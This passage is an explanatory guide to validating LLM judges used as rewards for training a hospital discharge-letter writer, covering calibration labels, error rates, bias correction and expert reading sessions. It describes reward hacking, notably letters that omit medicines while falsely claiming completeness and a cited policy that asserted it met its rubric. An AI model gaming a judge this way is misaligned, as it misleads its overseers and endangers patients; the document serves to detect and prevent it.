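When developers pick the best of several judges on one set of labelled letters, the winner's figures usually overstate its performance slightly, because part of its lead is luck. The hospital therefore has to measure the chosen judge again on letters that weren't used to choose it.

### Building the calibration set

The calibration set should contain letters written by the policy itself, one per note, from a random sample of the notes it will train on. If the developers choose letters that look interesting, the measured error rates will apply only to letters of that kind. They should count any letters with planted doses separately, because a planted dose may be easier to spot than one the policy makes up.

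The nurse should do the labelling, because cheaper labellers introduce more errors. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports a test in which three administrative assistants graded school essays and three research assistants graded answers about biology. On average, their scores differed from the experts' by 16% of the scale on the essays and 19% on the biology answers, compared with 13% and 12% for GPT-4.1. The groups were tiny, but a hospital that relied on such labels could easily mistake the labellers' errors for the judge's.

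Labellers should finish their work before they see the judge's verdict, which might sway them. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two annotators worked from the exact prompt the model received, and saw neither the model's labels nor each other's. An error counted only if both annotators flagged it. For invented doses, the hospital would do better to have both labellers go back to the note if either one flags a dose.

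A second nurse should label perhaps 50 of the letters so the developers can see how often two people agree. The nurse should also say whether each letter is fit to sign. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that the final label should be checked as well as its parts because most of the small decisions can be right while the way they are combined is wrong. If each of five verdicts had an independent 85% chance of being right, all five would be right for only 44% of letters.

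Finally, the developers set aside some of the labelled letters and use them only once, at the end. They can consult the rest as often as they like while adjusting the judge prompt. Otherwise, the prompt can come to fit the quirks of the labelled letters and do worse on new ones. Tools for building judges rarely keep the two sets apart, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

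### Accuracy, error rates and kappa

Suppose the nurse labels a first batch of 40 letters on all five criteria, which gives 200 verdicts. A penalty criterion counts as met here when the letter avoids the fault. The figures are invented.

| | Judge credits | Judge does not credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse marks as met | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Nurse marks as not met | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

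Accuracy is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the nurse agree, (114 + 56) / 200 = 0.85. The true positive rate is the share of met criteria that the judge credits, 114 / 120 = 0.95. The true negative rate is the share of unmet criteria that it does not credit, 56 / 80 = 0.70. Of the 138 criteria the judge credits, 24 (17%) are unmet.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

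kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The nurse marks 60% of the criteria as met, and the judge marks 69%. If they decided independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.69 + 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.538, or 53.8%, of the verdicts. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

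The judge has an accuracy of 0.85 even though it credits 30% of the failures it sees. Accuracy and kappa also depend on the share of letters that are good, as the next table shows for a judge whose two rates stay at 0.95 and 0.70.

| Share of criteria really met | Accuracy | Kappa | Share of credits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.61 | 3% |

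The developers should therefore report the two rates, and use accuracy or kappa only to compare judges on the same letters. For a single number, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. Here J is 0.65. For yes/no verdicts, J equals the reward gain described earlier.

### How far to trust the rates

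The true negative rate rests on only 80 verdicts. For a rate r measured on n independent verdicts, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.70 and n = 80, the margin of error on the true negative rate is 0.10, so the real rate could plausibly lie between 0.60 and 0.80. The margin on the true positive rate is 0.04. If each of the five criteria has 16 failures, the margin on each criterion's true negative rate grows to about 0.22.

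Even these margins are too narrow, because verdicts on the same letter are not independent. The medicines criterion and the invented-dose penalty both concern doses, so a judge that misreads one dose can get both verdicts wrong. A fluent letter may also make the judge lenient on every criterion. Suppose the 80 failures come from 20 poor letters with four each, and the judge's errors within a letter have a correlation of 0.3. By the same formula used for a panel of judges, four such verdicts count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 2.1, independent ones. The 80 verdicts then carry as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the margin grows from 10 points to 14.

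A simple remedy is to bootstrap by letter. The developers draw 40 letters at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keep all five verdicts for each. They recompute the rates, repeat the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler likewise advises resampling whatever unit the evaluation originally sampled.

### Correcting a pass rate

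Known error rates make it possible to correct the judge's pass rate on letters that nobody has labelled. The judge credits most of the criteria that are met and some that are not, so

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

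If the judge gives credit in 69% of 10,000 verdicts on new letters, the corrected rate is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. For the hospital, the interval is plus or minus about 7 percentage points.

The nurse's 200 labels alone put the rate at 0.60 with the same margin of 7 points, so the 10,000 extra verdicts did not make the estimate any more precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same limit on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for corrected verdicts to be more precise than the human labels alone.

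Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same data. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = nurse's rate on the labelled letters + λ × (judge's rate on all letters − judge's rate on the labelled letters)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge tracks the nurse. In the example, the best value is about 0.73, which cuts the margin to 5 points if the labelled letters are a random sample of the whole batch. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if its squared correlation with the human is below 0.2, and the method worthwhile if it is at least 0.4, which the hospital's judge meets at 0.47.

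The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of numeric scores, tests on raw judge scores had the highest false positive rate when agreement was "almost perfect" by many of the usual measures. This is probably because collecting more scores narrows the error bars but does not reduce a small, steady bias.

### Why the correction fails after training

The correction formula still works if the share of good letters changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Training breaks this condition because it discourages the failures the judge catches while leaving alone, or even rewarding, the ones it misses.

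In the example, the judge catches 56 failures and misses 24. Suppose training removes 50 of the failures it catches and none of the others. Of the 200 criteria judged on the new letters, 170 (85%) are now truly met. The judge catches only 6 of the remaining 30 failures, so its true negative rate has dropped from 0.70 to 0.20, although the judge hasn't changed and the policy has learned no new way to fool it. The judge marks about 93% of the criteria as met. With the old error rates, the formula adjusts this to 97%, which is further from the true 85%.

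Fiedler used exam questions with known answers to measure how much a judge's error rates can differ between two models it judges. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

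For this purpose, the policies before and after training count as two different models. If the hospital wants to know how many criteria the trained policy meets, the nurse has to label a new random sample of letters written by that policy.

### When people disagree

All these figures are calculated as if the nurse's label were correct, although another nurse might have labelled some letters differently. The largest test of this problem in medicine comes from HealthBench, whose developers checked their grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who had marked the same answers on the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these labels in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The labels cover 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

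The grader's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Physicians measured against one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Disagreement between physicians limits the accuracy a judge can score against their labels. Nearly all cases had labels from two physicians, who agreed 77.5% of the time. If each physician independently gives the right label with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.775 when a is about 0.87. A flawless judge would therefore match any one physician on about 87% of cases. An accuracy of 0.85 would be close to the ceiling on labels like these, but poor where two nurses almost always agree on the label.

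Even if a judge model agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other, it is less safe to train on than the judgments of a group of physicians, because a single judge repeats its own errors, while the errors of individual physicians partly cancel out.

Some disagreement is avoidable. The split rate was 28.0% where physicians had tagged a conversation as lacking context or ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where they saw no uncertainty. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but when the hospital's two nurses differ, the developers should still first check whether the note or the criterion left something out, since that is easy to do.

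Any remaining disagreement may be a real difference of opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that ambiguous items may have no single correct label, so agreement with a majority vote can be a misleading test. The hospital should keep both nurses' labels and report the judge's error rates separately for the letters on which the nurses agree. It should also have the nurse relabel 20 letters some weeks later to check for consistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same biopsies twice repeated a diagnosis of abnormal cells only 53% of the time.

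### Simple and elaborate graders

If the judge agrees poorly with the nurse, a more elaborate grading procedure may not help. In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues compared five procedures on four sets of expert-graded answers: school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

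| Procedure | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| One call for each item on the experts' list | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Sub-criteria that a model has derived, with fitted weights | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Automatic prompt tuning on synthetic answers | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

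The plain prompt was best or nearly best everywhere. The two procedures at the bottom of the table both relied on answers that one model had written to specification and another had scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning fitted those artificial answers and then failed on real ones, which is a good reason to tune a judge prompt only on letters that the policy wrote and a person labelled.

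The results don't rule out the hospital's plan of one call per criterion. Separate calls helped some weaker models on the biology answers, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. The study also used older models that did not reason before scoring, and an average distance doesn't distinguish generous errors from harsh ones. The hospital can choose between separate and combined calls by running both on its own calibration set and comparing their true negative rates.

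### One scale for different prompts

A judge can rank the letters for each note correctly and still give scores that mean different things for different notes. This is most obvious when the judge compares letters with one another, because each score is then relative to the other letters for that note. Relative scores are enough for GRPO. But if the hospital wants to send every letter below a fixed score to a second nurse, a score has to mean the same thing for every note.

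Examiners have a similar problem with students who sit different exams. Item response theory solves it if the exams share some questions. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, apply the idea to documents that a search engine has found. A judge first compares the documents for one query in groups of ten, which gives each document a relative score s. It then decides whether each document meets five yes/no criteria, which are the same for every query and range from easy ("on topic") to hard ("treats the topic in depth"). The method fits this model to the verdicts:

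P(document meets the criterion) = σ(γ × (τ × s + α − β))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The criterion's difficulty β and its sharpness γ, which is how sharply it separates good documents from bad, are the same for all queries. Each query has its own τ and α, which scale and shift its scores to fit the verdicts on the shared criteria. Because τ is always positive, this doesn't change the order of scores within a query.

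In the hospital example, suppose the best letter for each of two notes has s = 1, with γ = τ = 1 and β = 0. If α is 0 for the first note and −2 for the second, the calibrated scores are 1 and −1. The first letter then has a 73% chance of meeting the criterion and the second has a 27% chance, even though each is the best letter for its note.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the existing labels. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. They tested only document search, and they deliberately made the graders' questions resemble the five criteria. They suggest using the calibrated score as a training reward, but have not tried it.

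In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a related score. Their model infers the quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts on the rubric's criteria, so two answers with the same point total can earn different rewards. Across four datasets, the policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual weighted sum, with one training run per method. The quality scale is specific to each rubric, so scores from different prompts aren't comparable.

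Both methods assume that the criteria measure one underlying quality. The hospital's rubric fits this assumption badly, because a letter written in plain language can still contain an invented dose. A separate scale for each kind of fault would make more sense than a single scale for the whole letter.

### How many labels to collect

Published advice on how many examples to label varies because it serves different purposes. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples with more failures than passes, a target of 85% agreement, and another 20 examples for a final test. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval for a corrected pass rate below 10 points. In that example, however, the judge passes answers exactly as often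 as it would if they were all bad, so the estimate is zero and the interval extends only above it. The hospital's interval with 200 labels is 14 points wide.

The margin formula gives 85% agreement a margin of error of 13 points with 30 examples, and 16 points with the 20 in the final test. A set that small can reveal that a judge has misunderstood a criterion, but it can't distinguish a judge with 85% agreement from one with 75%. The advice to include more failures is sound. If there were two failures for every pass, the hospital's judge would score 78% and miss the target, which it just reaches on the nurse's 200 labels.

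For a true negative rate of about 0.70, the margin depends on the number of failures in the set:

| Failures labelled for one criterion | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points |
| 80 | 10 points |
| 320 | 5 points |

If 40% of letters fail a criterion, 200 letters supply the 80 failures needed for a margin of 10 points. If only 10% fail, 200 letters supply 20 failures, and the nurse would need to label 800 letters to reach the same margin. The developers can save effort by spreading the labels unevenly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient when people label more of the cases where the judge's ratings predict theirs poorly.

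If the developers look for extra failures only among the letters the judge rejected, they leave out the failures it missed, and the true negative rate comes out too high. They should also sample from the letters the judge credited, and weight the two groups by their real shares of all the letters.

Rare and dangerous faults need the most labels. If a judge catches all n planted dosing errors, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A perfect result on 50 planted errors is therefore compatible with a judge that misses 6% of them, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300.

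## Reading the highest and lowest scores with the intended user

Training moves the policy towards the letters that the judge scores highest. A mistake that the judge makes only on those letters can therefore do a lot of damage while barely lowering its average agreement with the nurse, which counts every letter equally. Before training, the developers should read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring letters with the nurse.

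### How training multiplies a rare error

With a KL penalty, the policy that would best balance reward against drift has a known form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

Suppose 1% of the policy's letters leave out a medicine but end with "This letter covers everything in your doctor's note", and the judge takes that sentence at its word. It gives these letters 1.0 and all the others 0.6. At a beta of 0.1, the gap of 0.4 makes each faulty letter exp(4), or about 55, times as probable relative to the others. The faulty letters' share becomes

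0.01 × 54.6 / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) = 0.36

At a beta of 0.05, the factor is exp(8), or about 2,981, and the share is 97%.

Mistakes about bad letters matter much less. If the judge gave 0.2 to another 1% of letters that deserve zero, those letters would make up only about 0.02% of the output at a beta of 0.1.

Real training usually stops before it reaches this policy, which limits the damage. But GRPO also rescales rewards, which the formula doesn't account for. In a group of eight, this would increase one faulty letter's lead from 0.4 to 3.0, and the penalty would restrain it less.

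A calibration set of 200 random letters would contain about two of the faulty ones, too few to change any agreement figure noticeably. They would barely change the average error either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its automated reference judge was off by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with scores that two of the paper's researchers gave to answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. If the faulty letters in the example deserve zero, they add only 0.01 to the average error of the judge scoring the letters.

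Someone who reads 50 random letters has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing none with the fault. If the developers score 2,000 letters and sort them, the 20 or so faulty ones appear at the top. Sorting can still miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs in one letter in 2,000 and also scores 1.0 would grow to 60% of the output at a beta of 0.05, but there is a 37% chance that a sample of 2,000 would contain no examples of it.

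### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a more general version of this argument. They describe an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and treat a bad judge as one that shuffles these ranks. Let u be the rank the judge gives an answer and q(u) its true rank. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

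win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) × exp(u / beta) du / (beta × (exp(1 / beta) − 1))

The divisor makes the weights add up to 1. The KL divergence depends only on beta, so all such judges move the policy equally far from its starting point, but some move it in a worse direction.

Suppose one judge ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, and another judge does the opposite. Each orders three-quarters of random pairs correctly, so they score the same on a test of average agreement. At a beta of 0.1, the formula gives a win rate of 90% for a perfect judge, about 90% for the judge that is wrong about the worse half, and only 60% for the judge that is wrong about the better half.

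Zhang and colleagues calculate that a policy trained with a judge that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly soon comes close to the best achievable win rate as it moves away from its starting point. Their proof assumes that two answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it doesn't apply to a judge that gives one of two equally good letters a higher score because of a reassuring sentence.

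In practice, rubrics often give excellent and merely good answers the same score. The researchers' workflow tries to break these ties:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers with it. The answers come from stronger models, because the policy itself rarely writes excellent ones.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to separate them.
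4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the comparison is repeated on the new top two.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind a young girl's eye and tied at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for whether the answer called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

To test the workflow, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on different versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool contained answers from 16 leading models.

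| Answers used to revise the rubrics | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | *PRBench*, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four great pairs from the diverse pool | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

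Better answers to compare led to better policies. In longer training runs, policies with the original rubrics or a single comparison peaked early and then declined quickly, while those with the most refined rubrics held their scores for much longer. The rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers rose from 40.3% to 49.2% with four great pairs and to 47.9% with diverse ones. (These figures count ties as errors, so 40% isn't worse than chance.)

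Some of the benefit could come from the stronger models' knowledge. But a policy fine-tuned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers won only 25.8% of the health comparisons, which suggests that the rubrics also helped. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers did this to rule out disagreements between the rubric writer and the final judge, but it meant that no person checked whether the winning answers were better. HealthBench and *PRBench* partly address this, since experts wrote their criteria.

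For the hospital, the nurse can do the comparison that GPT-4.1 did here. Two letters that both got full marks are a good place to start, because the nurse may see at once that one is better for a reason the rubric doesn't include.

### The reading session

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) lists the one-word answers that ten reward models scored highest and lowest for questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The lists differed starkly between models, even those from the same developer. The hospital's letters are too long for it to score every possible one, so it has to work from a sample. The numbers in the procedure below are invented.

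1. **Sample.** The untrained policy writes ten letters for each of 200 notes, at the temperature that training will use.
2. **Score.** The chosen judge applies the full rubric to all 2,000 letters. This takes 10,000 calls, which would cost less than $2 with Gemma 4 26B at the price given earlier.
3. **Select.** The developers put together a stack of 100 letters, as in the table below.
4. **Hide.** They remove the scores and any sign of where a letter came from, and shuffle the stack. Each letter comes with its discharge note.
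5. **Read.** The nurse marks each letter as one to send or not to send and gives the reason in a few words.
6. **Reveal.** The developers show the scores and the verdicts on each criterion, and go through the disagreements with the nurse.
7. **Count.** They check which features are commoner among high-scoring letters than among the rest.

| Letters in the stack | Number | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
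| Highest and lowest scores overall | 20 + 20 | They show what the judge rewards and penalises most |
| Highest and lowest score for the same note, from ten notes | 10 + 10 | GRPO compares letters for the same note |
| Best of 64 letters, for ten more notes | 10 | They imitate the pressure of training |
| Random letters | 20 | They show what is normal for this policy |
| Planted letters | 10 | Their quality is already known |

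The overall ranking isn't enough because some notes are easier than others. A note with one medicine and no follow-up leaves little to get wrong, so its letters may fill the top places. Comparing letters for the same note removes this effect.

The best-of-64 letters need 640 more samples, but they are much more likely to show a rare fault than the top letter in a group of ten. The fault in the earlier example would appear at least once in 10% of groups of ten letters and in 47% of groups of 64. Letters with the fault get the highest score, so about five of the ten best-of-64 letters would contain it. That share is not far above the 36% the formula predicts at a beta of 0.1.

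Hundreds of letters may tie with full marks, which makes it harder to select the top ones. The developers can draw at random from the tied letters or sort them by the judge's probabilities. Training makes ties more common. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers had full marks for 41.2% of the prompts.

Many of the same policy's answers, including some with top scores, claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers used keywords to find these answers and had Qwen3-32B grade them again, with instructions not to reward the claims alone. The average score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The stricter prompt probably also lowered some deserved scores, so the claims may not explain the whole drop. A nurse who checked a letter that made such claims against the note would still see what it left out.

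The scores stay hidden for the same reason as during labelling of the calibration set. In a deployed system described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the judge and a first reviewer also label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then makes the final decision.

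The nurse's reasons matter as much as the decisions. A decision not to send could be due to a wrong dose, a cold tone or a missing phone number, and only some of these are in the rubric. It also helps if the nurse underlines the words that caused the objection. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had expert writers mark passages this way in 150 news articles to find out which qualities make people call a text "slop".

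After revealing the scores, the developers should record which of four causes explains each disagreement between the nurse and the judge. The judge may have misapplied a criterion, or correctly applied one that rewards the wrong thing. The rubric may have no criterion for what the nurse noticed, or the nurse may have missed something. The developers should wait to change the rubric until they have seen all the disagreements.

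Some features are too innocuous for anyone to object to in a single letter, like the creature metaphors that spread through OpenAI's models, so the developers also need to count. Suppose a program finds the sentence "You are in good hands" in 90 of the 200 highest-scoring letters (45%) and in 180 of the other 1,800 (10%). It's then in 13.5% of letters overall. If the top letters score 1.0 and the others 0.6, the exponential formula predicts that the sentence will appear in

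(0.1 × 54.6 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) = 0.40

or 40% of letters at a beta of 0.1. The nurse can say whether that would be welcome. A feature may also be common at the top only because it accompanies good letters, so the developers should remove the sentence from a few letters and see whether their scores fall. If they check a hundred features at the usual 5% significance level, about five will stand out by chance.

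### Why the stack should contain planted answers

Ranking the policy's own letters can't show how the judge scores letters unlike any the policy writes. If every letter in the sample is mediocre, the judge may rank them sensibly and still give a low score to an excellent one. The developers can test this by adding letters by experienced nurses.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that judges can fail this test badly. The researchers removed one section from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When the judges compared the two versions in both orders, they preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section, the model's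 version scored higher every time.

The generated rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded a section that restated the whole paper and penalised the experts for details they had left out on purpose. A rubric for discharge letters could have the same problem, since a nurse may deliberately leave out a test result that would only worry the patient.

Other comparisons had similar results. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an automated judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, a gap that large means the judge would almost never prefer the human review. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, with a correlation of 0.552, so it failed mainly on the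 harder question of overall quality. In *on slop 1*, a LessWrong forum post, the writer ranked human and model-rewritten texts without knowing which was which. He preferred the human text in 90% of cases, and his judge preferred it in 5%. When the judge picked the best of five versions of one paragraph, he thought its choice was worse than the paragraph he had started with.

Meta's remedy is to correct the rubrics using expert texts. A model receives the instructions for writing rubrics, the current difference in score between expert and model sections, and the cases where the model's section wrongly scored higher. It is then told to revise the instructions so that the experts' sections score higher relative to the model's because of real quality, not superficial signs of human authorship. Li and colleagues used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for training and five for validation. On the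 validation papers, the experts' sections initially scored 4.2 points lower than the model's, but after the revisions they scored up to 2.76 points higher. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection and a focus on the section's purpose.

Such rubrics could reward text for being human-written rather than well written. The researchers tested this by comparing GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of different quality. The best-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37, so the rubrics do seem to respond to quality.

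The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In blind comparisons on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the result was 19 to 1. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model's rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers attributed the small gain partly to the judge being too weak.

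One of them, Jason Weston, announced on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the claim rests on 38 human judgments, 18 of them by researchers assessing sections of their own papers. With 18 comparisons, the 95% interval for the trained model's win rate runs from about 67% to 97%, so the improvement is probably real. But all 38 judgments compared the trained model with the untrained one. Nobody compared it with a model trained on ordinary rubrics, so the judgments don't establish how much of the gain came from the expert texts.

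The evidence that the original judges failed is stronger than the evidence for the remedy, and the hospital can easily check for the same failure. The developers take five letters that other nurses wrote and signed, remove the names, and score each one alongside the policy's ten letters for the same note. If the nurse would send the human letters but they usually score in the bottom half, the judge or the rubric is faulty.

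The developers also plant five bad letters in the stack. To make each one, they take a letter with full marks and change one dose to a number that isn't in the note. Under the hospital's rubric, the letter's score should fall from 1.0 to 0.1. The developers also use these letters to check the nurse's reading. If the nurse would send two of the five, the stack is probably too long for one sitting, and the nurse's other decisions should be reviewed again.

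### How criteria change during reading

The nurse's standards may change during the session. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match the grades. The task was to have a model extract well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were.

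The drift took two forms. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most entities were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Another, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

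A study of nine people doing one task for at most 40 minutes can't show how common drift is or whether it eventually stops. Shankar and colleagues suspect it doesn't stop, because the participants adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. The finding fits their observation that teachers revise marking schemes as they read more students' work.

The session is meant to produce new criteria. If the nurse realises at the thirtieth letter that patients need a phone number, the nurse should reread the earlier letters to check for one. A relaxed criterion is more worrying, because the nurse may have become used to the policy's faults. After 60 letters full of abbreviations, a letter with only two may look acceptable, but the patient who receives it won't have seen the others.

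The developers can check for this by showing the nurse the first 20 letters again at the end, in a different order. They should ask about every changed decision and keep both the old and the new answer. Some standards shouldn't change, so the nurse and the developers should agree before they start that a letter with an invented dose is always "not to send". If a criterion's meaning changes, the nurse has to redo the calibration labels that used the old meaning before anyone measures the judge again.

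### Whether such sessions improve the trained policy

There appears to be no direct test of this. A test would involve training one policy on a rubric revised after a reading session and another on the original, then having people compare the results.

The closest study is *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. They checked the rubric against held-out expert grades, then trained the model with GRPO and a beta of 0.1. With the rubric in the reward, the top three search results contained the answer for 74.0% of questions. The figure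 was 71.9% with a reward based only on search results, the same as for the original questions without rewriting.

The gain was similar whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward, so it doesn't depend on one particular weight. But the study didn't compare this rubric with one written without experts, so any sensible rubric might have helped as much. The experts also graded a sample chosen to include successes and failures of several kinds, rather than the highest- and lowest-scoring examples.

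Studies of judging without training give some further support. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge assessing code repairs had a kappa of only 0.38 with human raters when it used rubrics drafted by a model. After experts removed factual errors and unnecessary requirements from the drafts, agreement improved considerably, and the share of accepted repairs that were valid rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

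Models can also clarify a rubric without any human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this made judges agree more with one another but not more with people. A person who reads the letters therefore seems to add something that another round of automatic editing doesn't. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system built on this idea. A model adjusts the rubric wherever the judge's labels or reasons differ from people's, and a weekly sample of human ratings shows when to adjust it again.

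The case for the session thus rests mainly on the arithmetic of the exponential weights and on *Chasing the Tail*, in which a model made the comparisons. Even without a direct test, the session is a reasonable precaution, because it takes the nurse a few hours and training can multiply a rare fault many times. The hospital could also run a small version of that test by briefly training two policies, one with each rubric, and having a nurse who wasn't at the session choose between their letters for 50 notes. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

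### The limits of one nurse's judgment

A reward based on one nurse's decisions also reproduces that nurse's habits. Two people can read the same criterion in opposite ways. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, everyone wanted outputs without hashtags. For a tweet with "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant.

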